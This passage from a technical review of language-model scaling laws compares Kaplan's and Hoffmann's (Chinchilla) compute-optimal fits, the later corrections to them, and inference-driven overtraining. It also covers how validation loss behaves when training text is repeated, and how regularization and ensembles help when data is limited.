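| 1,000,000 | 31 trillion | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

The predictions in the last row are impossible if L(D) is right. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at roughly 10⁴ petaflop-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 1.7 nats per token, and warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. One passage in their paper gives the number of tokens as 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26, about twice the amount in the table, which moves the crossing to near 10⁵ petaflop-days.

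At least one of the laws must break down at or before the crossing. Kaplan's group conjectured that the crossing might also mark the point where a transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text, and they based their tentative estimate of the irreducible loss on this conjecture.

Henighan and colleagues found the same conflict in their image models and suggested a less dramatic explanation. In one pass over the data, a small model learns only part of what it could from each token, and a larger model learns more. Part of the gain from a larger model therefore comes from approaching the limit set by the data. Once a model learns nearly everything it can in a single pass, that gain runs out, and the loss can fall only as fast as new data allows. If data kept growing as C^0.27, the loss would then fall as about C^(−0.03) instead of C^(−0.05), so it would be better to shift compute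 from model size to data.

GPT-3 was already near this limit. By the L(D) formula, the lowest possible loss with 300 billion tokens is 1.64, and the fitted curve puts GPT-3 at 1.73, about 6 per cent higher. The blog post *the scaling inconsistency* explains that the 10 per cent rule no longer makes sense there, because a model can come closer than that to its best possible loss in one pass. The post predicted that data would soon become the main constraint, and that training on text alone would not remain productive much beyond GPT-3 because the web held too little additional text. Losses did not level off in that way. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that losses on OpenAI's own code have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

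Kaplan and colleagues gave other reasons for caution. They had no theory to explain the laws, so they could not say when to trust them. They had not tuned regularization, and they might have overlooked another setting, such as the initialization scale. Their doubts about the critical batch size and about learning rates in short runs also bear directly on how to divide compute.

### How the advice shaped models from 2020 to 2022

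For the next two years, developers put most of their additional compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this to Kaplan's results and to the example of GPT-3, whose 300 billion training tokens became a common choice. The sizes and token counts below come from their paper and from *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), and compute is calculated as 6 × N × D.

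| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (petaflop-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3,600 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3,700 |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | 42 billion | 0.2 | 600 |
| Yuan | 245 billion | 180 billion | 0.7 | 3,100 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5,800 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 9,900 |

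Some developers increased model size even more than Kaplan's exponents implied. Training Megatron-Turing NLG took 2.7 times as much compute as training GPT-3. Under Kaplan's exponents, that increase corresponds to 2.1 times the parameters and 1.3 times the training tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG's developers instead used three times the parameters and 10% fewer tokens.

The team behind BLOOM, an openly developed multilingual model, chose fewer parameters and more text than were optimal under Kaplan's scaling law. They had 384 processors for 18 weeks, which they estimated at 4,500 petaflop-days after a safety margin. Under their own scaling law, which reproduced Kaplan's, the best use of that compute was 392 billion parameters and 165 billion tokens. They treated the first figure as an upper limit on model size and the second as a lower limit on text. They settled on 176 billion parameters because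 they wanted to train on 300 to 400 billion tokens, so that the less common languages would get enough text. They later noted that the best split under Hoffmann's analysis would have been about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, but they did not have that much good multilingual text.

Results from DeepMind's Gopher family were an early sign that large models were getting too little data. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae et al., 2021) plotted loss against model size for the family on several collections of text. The models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. The 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, fitted the line on a collection of books but was clearly off it on many of the others, most of all on a set of news summaries. Rae and colleagues suggested that either they had trained Gopher for too short a time or the power law no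 longer held at that size.

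## The Chinchilla result and why it differed from Kaplan's

Gopher's loss was higher than the trend in its model family predicted, possibly because it was trained on too little text. To investigate, Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with the 1.7 used for GPT-3.

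For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan's fits imply a model about 5.5 times larger trained on 1.8 times as many tokens, whereas Hoffmann's result implies increasing both model size and tokens about 3.2 times.

### Three ways to find the best model size

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute in three ways, all using the training loss, smoothed over neighbouring steps, instead of the validation loss. The training loss is a fair estimate of the loss on held-out text here because their runs made less than one pass over the text, so each batch was new to the model when its loss was measured.

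The first method in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" plots loss against compute over the whole of each training run. At each of 1,500 amounts of compute, the paper finds the run with the lowest loss and records its model size and the number of tokens it has trained on so far. It then fits power laws relating model size and token count to compute.

The second method uses only the final loss of each run. The researchers fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, giving each model just enough tokens to use up the budget. As model size increases within a budget, the final loss falls and then rises, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest get too little training. The researchers fitted a parabola to the losses for each budget to estimate the model size with the lowest loss.

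The third method fits one formula for the loss to all the final results and calculates the best split from it.

| Method | Best parameter count grows as | Best token count grows as | Tokens for 1 billion parameters | Tokens for 67 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower edge of training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 20 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Valleys at fixed compute | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 20 billion | 1.7 trillion |
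| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 27 billion | 4.1 trillion |

The first two methods agree closely, and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from them. The third gives 27 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 61 for the larger.

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their second method on two other collections of text. The exponent for parameters was 0.50 on C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 on program code from GitHub. They also compared their recommended model size with Kaplan's at a budget of 10²¹ operations. Kaplan's fit gives 4.7 billion parameters if the batch is at the critical size, where training uses twice the minimum compute, while their first method gives 2.9 billion. They trained one model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

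On logarithmic axes, the line relating the best model size to compute bent slightly downward at high compute, so even Hoffmann's estimates may be too large for the biggest compute budgets.

### The additive loss formula

The formula in the third method is now the most widely used scaling law for language models:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, and the size and data terms add the loss from having only N parameters and only D training tokens. N includes the embeddings here. With the fitted constants, the formula is

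L = 1.693 + 406.4 / N^0.3392 + 410.7 / D^0.2849

The best split follows from the same reasoning as Kaplan's. With compute fixed at C = 6 × N × D, the loss is lowest where a small change in N moves the two terms by equal and opposite amounts:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

Replacing D with C / (6N) and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)), or about 1.30. The exponent for parameters is 0.2849 / (0.3392 + 0.2849) = 0.456, and the exponent for tokens is 0.544. They would be equal if α and β were equal. For the compute that DeepMind used on Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³ operations, the formula gives 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens.

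### Gopher against Chinchilla

The three methods put the best size for Gopher's compute between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the top of this range and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It has as many layers as Gopher but half the width. The formula predicts these losses:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
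| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.693 | 1.693 |
| Size term | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Data term | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Predicted loss | 1.967 | 1.920 |

Being four times smaller raises Chinchilla's loss by 0.03 nats, but training on more text lowers it by 0.08. The net reduction is a little under 0.05 nats, or 2.4 per cent, which lowers perplexity by 4.5 per cent.

The measured gains were larger than the predicted 2.4 per cent. On WikiText-103, perplexity fell from 7.75 to 7.16, which corresponds to a 3.9 per cent fall in loss. In the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, Chinchilla needed fewer bits per byte than Gopher on all 19 of the subsets that Hoffmann and colleagues list. The reduction ranged from 2.7 per cent on mathematics problems to 16 per cent on old books from Project Gutenberg, with a median of 4.2 per cent. These percentages can be compared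 with the prediction because they do not depend on whether the loss is per token, word or byte.

The formula describes DeepMind's own mixture of text, so it is unlikely to match results on other collections exactly. Leakage of test passages into the training data probably also helped Chinchilla. Chinchilla processed over four times as much text as Gopher, including 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, so it had more chances to memorise any leaked passages. Hoffmann's group therefore put more weight on question-answering tests. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0.

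DeepMind also changed the training method for Chinchilla, using AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay differently, and storing a more precise copy of the parameters. These changes clearly lowered the loss in a test with a 680-million-parameter model. Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher therefore shows that a model a quarter of the size can do better for the same compute, but not how much of the gain came from dividing that compute differently between model size and training data.

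### Errors in the published fit

The third method's disagreement with the other two turned out to be a mistake in the fitting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt part of the data from a published chart, where the position of each dot gives a run's model size and compute, and its colour gives the loss. The colours limited the accuracy to about 0.01 nats. They recovered 245 runs and set aside five with unusually high losses, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. The best fit to the other 240 was

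L = 1.817 + 482.0 / N^0.3478 + 2,085 / D^0.3658

The exponent for parameters becomes 0.3658 / (0.3478 + 0.3658) = 0.513, in line with the first two methods.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes for the poor original fit. The first was rounding. The published paper gives β as 0.28, while comments in its source file give 0.2849. Because D is so large, this small difference has a large effect. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded exponent makes the data term 13 per cent too large, which adds about 0.04 nats to the predicted loss, almost as much as the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

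The second cause was the fitting program, which stopped before it reached the best constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the values so small that they met the program's stopping rule too soon. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues published the first version of their paper. Early stopping also explains why the original paper reported such a narrow range for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

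The table applies both sets of constants to Gopher's compute.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 4.8 trillion | 1.924 | 1.991 |
| 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.918 | 1.978 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.922 | 1.974 |
| 140 billion | 690 billion | 1.935 | 1.979 |
| 280 billion | 340 billion | 1.959 | 1.993 |

The corrected minimum is at 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter, which almost exactly matches Chinchilla's size and token count. The loss changes little near this minimum. At the same compute, doubling the model from 70 to 140 billion parameters raises the loss by only 0.004 nats, and using a model of Gopher's size raises it by about 0.02. The corrected formula predicts losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla as DeepMind trained them, about half the gap that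 the original constants give. This makes it more likely that leakage or better training methods contributed to the measured gains.

The flat valley also leaves the ratio uncertain. For budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with the data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) nevertheless confirmed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter after examining how the results respond to various changes in the original analysis.

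### Why leaving out embeddings raised Kaplan's exponent

Hoffmann's group suspected that the learning-rate schedule was part of the reason Kaplan's exponent for parameters was 0.73, while theirs was 0.50. Two independent studies in 2024 found better explanations.

Pearce and Song started from Hoffmann's formula and asked what exponent Kaplan's parameter count, which leaves out the embeddings, would have produced from it. If models keep the same ratio of width to depth, the parameters in the layers grow as the cube of the width, while the embeddings grow only in proportion to the width. The total is therefore

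total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N now excludes embeddings. Pearce and Song obtained the constant from the list of models in Hoffmann's study.

Suppose a model grows from 1 million to 100 million non-embedding parameters, a factor of 100. Its total parameter count grows from 5.7 million to 122 million, a factor of only 21, because embeddings made up most of the smaller model. If the optimal total parameter count grows as the square root of compute, the optimal non-embedding count must therefore grow faster. Leaving out the embeddings also understates the compute that small models use.

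Pearce and Song put this relation into the loss formula and derived the exponent at each model size. With the corrected constants, it falls from about 0.85 at 10 million non-embedding parameters to 0.61 at 100 million and 0.54 at 1 billion, and it approaches 0.51 for very large models. They then generated artificial training curves for 20 models covering Kaplan's range, from 790 to 1.58 billion parameters, and fitted a single power law to the lower edge of the curves. The fitted exponent was 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with the original ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

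An experiment with five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters, trained on a collection of books, supports the derivation. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. The models were tiny and the context was only 16 tokens, but the change in counting alone reproduced both published results.

### Warm-up and tuning

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result with new training runs and then corrected the suspected faults one after another. They analyzed more than 900 runs on two collections of web text, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives the exponent for the best parameter count after each change.

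| Setting | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's original settings | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorter warm-up for smaller models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tuned batch size and optimizer settings, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because they correspond to an earlier result. Kaplan's group first obtained 0.88 with their standard batch, then reduced it to 0.73 by correcting for batches that were too large.

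The last layer turns a model's internal numbers into a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, which takes up a large share of a small model's computation. Leaving it out understates compute by roughly 10 per cent for the largest models in the study and 90 per cent for the smallest. Kaplan's models probably used the same matrix for the last layer and the embeddings, so excluding the embeddings from the parameter count also removed the last layer from the compute count.

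The warm-up in Kaplan's runs lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the model size. For a small model, that is at least as long as the best run for its compute. Small models therefore needed extra tokens to get past the warm-up. At larger compute budgets this extra need disappeared, so the best token count appeared to grow more slowly with compute than it does, and the best model size more quickly. Porian and colleagues removed most of the effect by giving each model as many warm-up tokens as it has parameters.

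Kaplan's standard batch of 524,288 tokens caused a similar problem, because at small compute budgets a run of the best length had only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues found the best settings for small models and extended the trend to larger ones. Their batches ranged from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest. They also had to change how long Adam averages past gradients, because small batches make gradients noisy.

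With these corrections, their law predicts a model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's at the same compute. As a check, they kept the tuned settings but went back to the long warm-up and again left the last layer out of the compute count, and the exponent returned to 0.717. This is close to Kaplan's 0.73, which suggests that Kaplan's correction for batch size worked but did not fix the other two faults.

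The warm-up and tuning changes each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at small budgets, but hardly at all at large ones. A fault that affects only small runs changes the slope of the fitted line, so the error grows the further the line is extrapolated.

### How far the explanations agree

Both studies find that the largest single cause of the discrepancy is that Kaplan's counts left out a vocabulary-sized matrix. Pearce and Song point to the uncounted embedding parameters, and Porian and colleagues to the uncounted computation in the last layer, but the two matrices are the same size, so the corrections are similar.

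Pearce and Song disagree with Porian and colleagues about how much the difference in counting explains. In Pearce and Song's derivation, it accounts for nearly the whole difference between the exponents 0.50 and 0.73. In the experiments by Porian and colleagues, counting the last layer covers only about two-fifths of the distance from the starting exponent to 0.50, and warm-up and tuning account for most of the rest. Part of this disagreement comes from the starting exponents, which were 0.73 for Pearce and Song and more than 0.8 for Porian and colleagues. The experiments by Porian and colleagues are the better guide to how much each cause contributed, because a formula fitted to well-tuned runs cannot reveal a faulty warm-up. They also used about a thousand times more compute than Pearce and Song's small experiment.

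Both studies suggest that Hoffmann's explanation, the learning-rate decay, accounts for little of the difference from Kaplan's result. Porian and colleagues found that matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03, and they obtained 0.50 with no decay at all. When Pearce and Song replaced one cosine run per model size with several runs of different lengths, the exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.49, although Hoffmann's group expected it to fall. A constant learning rate also gave 0.49 when they used the best rate for each model, but 0.58 when they used a single rate for all sizes.

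Learning-rate decay still lowers the loss, and in Porian's runs it helped more as compute grew. It lowers the loss by similar amounts across model sizes, though, so the best size hardly changes. Porian and colleagues acknowledge that Hoffmann's group was closer to the truth if "schedule" includes the warm-up, but the evidence from Hoffmann's group concerned only the decay.

A remaining weakness is that Porian and colleagues chose their settings using runs at 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour models trained at that ratio. They checked for this and judged the effect small. Their runs were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

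The best ratio can also differ between datasets and training recipes. Porian and colleagues note that DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to cleaner text. Porian's group found 0.518 on the same dataset and suspects that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the data. The developers of MiniCPM, another model family, reported that their recipe favoured more tokens per parameter than Hoffmann's.

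### Training small models for longer

Most developers now train far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected the figures for 257 base models from their developers' reports. The median for standard models was

- about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters
- 1,040 from 1 to 10 billion
- 210 from 10 to 100 billion

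For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the median was 1,640 tokens per active parameter.

These models do not contradict Hoffmann's result, which minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute. A developer also pays to run the model afterwards, a stage known as inference. Each token then costs about 2 operations per parameter, because there is no backward pass. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore minimise the total over the model's lifetime:

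total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf

D is the number of training tokens, and D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process and generate for its users. The task is to find the N and D that reach a fixed target loss with the least total compute.

In one example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens of inference. Under Hoffmann's original constants, that model would train on about 1.7 trillion tokens. A 13.6-billion-parameter model reaches the same loss when trained on 2.84 times as many tokens.

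| | 30 billion parameters | 13.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.7 trillion | 4.8 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Inference compute | 6.0 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| Total | 9.0 × 10²³ | 6.6 × 10²³ |

The smaller model costs more to train but reduces the total cost by over a quarter. It becomes cheaper overall after about 2.6 trillion tokens of use. If the developer expects little use, the compute-optimal model is still better, so the developer has to estimate demand before training.

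Meta went much further with Llama 3, which it trained on 15 trillion tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter version, that is about 1,900 tokens per parameter. By the corrected loss formula, a compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with 34 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens, using less than a fifth of the training compute. But it would take about four times as much compute to run, so the smaller model would use less compute in total after about 11 trillion tokens of use. These estimates are rough because the formula's constants come from DeepMind's text and models.

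In the corrected formula, the size term does not shrink with more data, so a model smaller than about a seventh of the compute-optimal size could never reach the same loss. Sardana and colleagues looked for signs of such a limit by training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss kept falling in all of them, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and up to 1,000 for the others they trained longest.

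When fitted only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, the formula overestimated how much more text would help in the longest runs. Even when fitted to all runs, it matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model poorly. Hoffmann's constants also come mostly from runs with fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, so the calculations above probably make very long training look somewhat better than it is.

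Sampling many answers to each question strengthens the case for small models. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, set separate budgets for training and inference, and count a question as solved if any of the model's attempts is correct. A 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 billion operations to generate one token. A 1-billion-parameter model can make 70 attempts with the compute the larger model uses for one. The number of attempts a model can make is therefore inversely proportional to its size. Their formula adds a term to Hoffmann's loss that falls as the number of attempts grows.

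They fitted this formula, and a second one that predicts accuracy directly, to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. Under both, the best model is much smaller and trained on far more text than under Hoffmann's law. New models they trained in this range did better on the eight test tasks, and the advantage persisted after further training on examples of the tasks. The forecasts for large budgets are less certain because they extrapolate from models this small. The benefit also depends on recognising a correct answer among many wrong ones, which is easier for a program with tests than for an essay.

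Parameter count is an imperfect measure of how fast a model runs. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) found that smaller models sometimes respond more slowly than larger ones, and added a term for the model's shape to Hoffmann's formula. A likely reason is depth, since a model computes its layers one after another. A developer who needs fast responses may therefore prefer a wide, shallow model to a smaller one with more layers.

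The supply of text also limits the training of large models. Models with 1 to 10 billion parameters are typically trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a 70-billion-parameter model would need 73 trillion tokens.

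## What happens to validation loss when training text is repeated

A team that runs short of new text can train on the same text again. The first few extra passes usually lower the validation loss, each by less than the one before. After enough passes, the model overfits, and its validation loss rises while its training loss keeps falling. How soon this happens depends mainly on the size of the model, the amount of distinct text, and regularization (methods that discourage a model from memorising its training text).

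### Why the two losses separate

During a single pass through the training text, every batch is new, so a model can predict it well only by learning patterns that hold for text in general. When a passage is repeated, the model can also lower its loss by memorising what followed those particular words. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this with a simplified example in which part of each sequence carries a general pattern and the rest only identifies the sequence, as an unusual name might. Training can minimise the loss by relying almost entirely on the identifying part, which doesn't help predict new text.

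Memorising repeated text can also worsen a model's predictions on new text. A model that has memorised one continuation gives the alternatives very low probabilities, so its loss rises sharply whenever one of them comes next.

A larger model has more parameters to store details of its training text. When the training set contains more distinct text, the model has more to memorise, and chance patterns in a small sample tend to disappear in a larger one.

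*Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a 134-million-parameter model trained for 32 passes over only 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Validation loss fell to 4.97 nats after about five passes, then climbed to 7.80, raising perplexity from 144 to about 2,400.

The simplest remedy is early stopping: measure the validation loss regularly and end the run when it no longer falls.

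### Kaplan's formula for model size and dataset size

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on their full dataset and on subsets of it, the smallest 1,024 times smaller than the whole. All the models used 10 per cent dropout, which sets a random tenth of the numbers at certain points in the network to zero during training, so that the model cannot rely too much on any one of them. With early stopping, the test losses followed

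L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

where N excludes embeddings and D is the number of tokens in the dataset, however many times the model passes over them. The fitted values were α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³.

The formula becomes a power law in model size when data is unlimited, and in dataset size, D, when model size is unlimited. Kaplan's group made the data term proportional to 1/D because overfitting should depend on the variance from random sampling, which falls as 1/D. They considered this the most speculative of their assumptions. The table gives the losses the formula predicts.

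| Parameters | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens | Unlimited tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.65 | 3.34 | 3.30 | 3.29 |
| 100 million | 3.51 | 2.96 | 2.79 | 2.76 |
| 1 billion | 3.48 | 2.79 | 2.42 | 2.32 |

Going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the validation loss by 0.44 nats with unlimited text, but by only 0.03 nats with 100 million tokens.

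Dividing L(N, D) by the loss with unlimited data gives the relative cost of having too little text:

L(N, D) / L(N, ∞) = [1 + (N / N_c)^0.74 × D_c / D]^0.103

The proportional increase in loss from overfitting depends only on the ratio N^0.74 / D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the dataset. The dataset therefore has to grow only as N^0.74 to keep the increase constant, so a model with 8 times the parameters needs roughly 5 times the data. Kaplan and colleagues recommend at least 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens to keep the increase near 2 per cent. That is about 4 billion tokens for 100 million parameters and 23 billion for 1 billion parameters. Their whole dataset had about 23 billion tokens, which explains why only their largest models showed possible overfitting.

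The rule concerns how much distinct text a model needs when it trains until its loss stops falling. It does not show how best to use a fixed amount of compute.

The group also estimated when to stop. A run on limited text should follow nearly the same loss curve as a run on unlimited text until overfitting sets in, which gives a lower bound on the number of minimum steps:

S_stop ≥ 2,100 / [L(N, D) − L(N, ∞)]^(1/0.76)

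For a model with 100 million parameters trained on 1 billion tokens, the difference in loss is 0.19 nats and the bound is about 18,000 minimum steps. That is roughly 58,000 steps at the group's standard batch size, or 30 passes over the text.

The formula for L(N, D) fitted well except on the smallest subset, of about 20 million tokens. A full pass through that subset took only 40 steps and overfitting began very early, so Kaplan's group suspected that such tiny datasets behave differently. They used the same dropout rate throughout instead of tuning it for each combination of model and dataset. They chose a formula in which a larger model never has a higher loss, because they expected early stopping to guarantee this.

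### How much a repeated token is worth

Early stopping finds the lowest loss in a run, but a team also needs to know whether another pass is worth its compute. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters. The runs processed up to 900 billion tokens and made up to 1,500 passes over their text. To describe the results, the researchers kept Hoffmann's additive formula but replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller, effective number:

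D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Each repetition of the training text adds less than the one before. For a dataset of U distinct tokens, four passes are worth as much as 3.7U tokens of fresh text, 16 passes are worth 10.5U and 40 are worth 14.9U. These values depend on R, the number of passes after the first, and R*, a fitted constant of about 15. No number of passes can be worth more than 16U.

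Training on text repeated a few times gave a slightly higher validation loss than training on the same amount of new text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a validation loss 0.5 per cent higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion.

Repeating a small dataset also allowed much lower losses than a single pass over it. With 100 million distinct tokens, the models with the lowest loss had 20 to 60 times as many parameters as the compute-optimal size for one pass, and trained for 20 to 60 passes. This cut the loss by more than half but took about 7,000 times as much compute.

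Muennighoff's group applied a similar discount to parameters beyond the compute-optimal number. They concluded that extra compute should go to both model size and passes over the data, but slightly more to passes. In their formula, the loss levels off and never rises, although it did rise in some of their runs. They noted that Kaplan's results also include cases where a larger model did worse despite early stopping.

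Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, allow for this rise by adding a penalty. The simplest version of their formula is

L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N / U

The terms before the penalty count repeated tokens as if they were new. The penalty grows with the number of repetitions and with the number of parameters per distinct token, so doubling the model size on the same data doubles the penalty. The value of P is fitted to the training runs.

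The researchers then trained the models that three formulas recommended for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, with repeated tokens treated as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes over the data than Muennighoff's group does. They attribute the disagreement to the constants for fresh data, which Muennighoff's group took from Hoffmann's experiments. Those constants explained only 71 per cent of the variation in Muennighoff's own single-pass runs, while refitted constants explained 99 per cent. With the refitted constants, Muennighoff's data support the same advice as Lovelace's.

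In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compare repeated runs with measured single-pass curves rather than relying on a fitted formula. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs of 300 tokens per parameter. Four passes are therefore a reasonable rule of thumb but not a fixed limit.

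They also trained models of different sizes on the same 1 billion tokens. Validation loss was lowest after about 15 passes through the text for the model with 127 million parameters, but after only 4 for the one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew in proportion to model size, the best number of passes stayed near 4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The best number of passes therefore depends mostly on the amount of distinct text per parameter.

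Repeating each portion of the text several times in a row, instead of going through the whole dataset before starting again, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Program code could be repeated fewer times than books before the loss got worse, probably because code is more predictable.

### Stronger regularization and ensembles

Chai and Xiong used no dropout or weight decay, so the limits on repetition they found do not directly apply to models with strong regularization. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the lowest loss achievable with 200 million training tokens and unlimited compute.

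With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, even after the researchers tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each. The best loss was 3.75 nats. They then tuned weight decay as well. The best value rose from 0.8 for 150 million parameters to 3.2 for the two largest models, about 30 times the usual setting, and the loss now fell with every increase in size. It followed

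L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

with N in billions. Because weight decay keeps shrinking the parameters, a pattern has to recur often enough in the text to survive, which may be why it suppresses memorised details more than general patterns.

Kim and colleagues also trained ensembles, groups of models that differ only in their random starting values and the order in which they see the training text. To predict a token, an ensemble averages the models' log-probabilities and rescales the result so the probabilities add up to 1. Models that have memorised different details make different errors, and averaging partly cancels them. The table gives the lowest losses for each method.

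| Method | Lowest loss | Perplexity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay | 3.75 | 42.5 | Measured |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 30.9 | Extrapolated |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | 28.2 | Extrapolated |
| The same, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 | 26.3 | Extrapolated |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 23.8 | Extrapolated |

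The figure of 3.17 is the least certain because it comes from two extrapolations, first to ensembles with unlimited members at each of four model sizes, and then to unlimited model size. The measured gains were still large. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a loss below the 3.43 limit for a single model. The group estimates that the usual method would need 3.75 times as much text to match their best ensemble, which combined five 1.4-billion-parameter models.

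Large ensembles worked best when each model overfitted somewhat, with more passes over the text and less weight decay than is best for a model used alone. Running many models for every prediction takes a lot of compute, but a single model can be trained on text the ensemble generates. A 300-million-parameter model trained on the original text and on text from an eight-model ensemble reached a validation loss of 3.36 nats, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone.

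Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, worked out how to allocate a limited amount of compute. In their fits, the best weight decay rises by 32 per cent when the model doubles in size, rises by 58 per cent when the number of passes over the text doubles, and falls by 45 per cent when the amount of distinct text doubles.

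In one study with 100 million distinct tokens and fixed settings, validation loss fell to 3.35 nats at 10¹⁹ operations, then rose with more compute. Adjusting the settings and adding ensembles lowered it to 3.27 at the same compute and to below 3.20 at 10²⁰ operations. According to the study's formula, extra compute should go to training more models, while model size and the number of passes over the data stay nearly constant.

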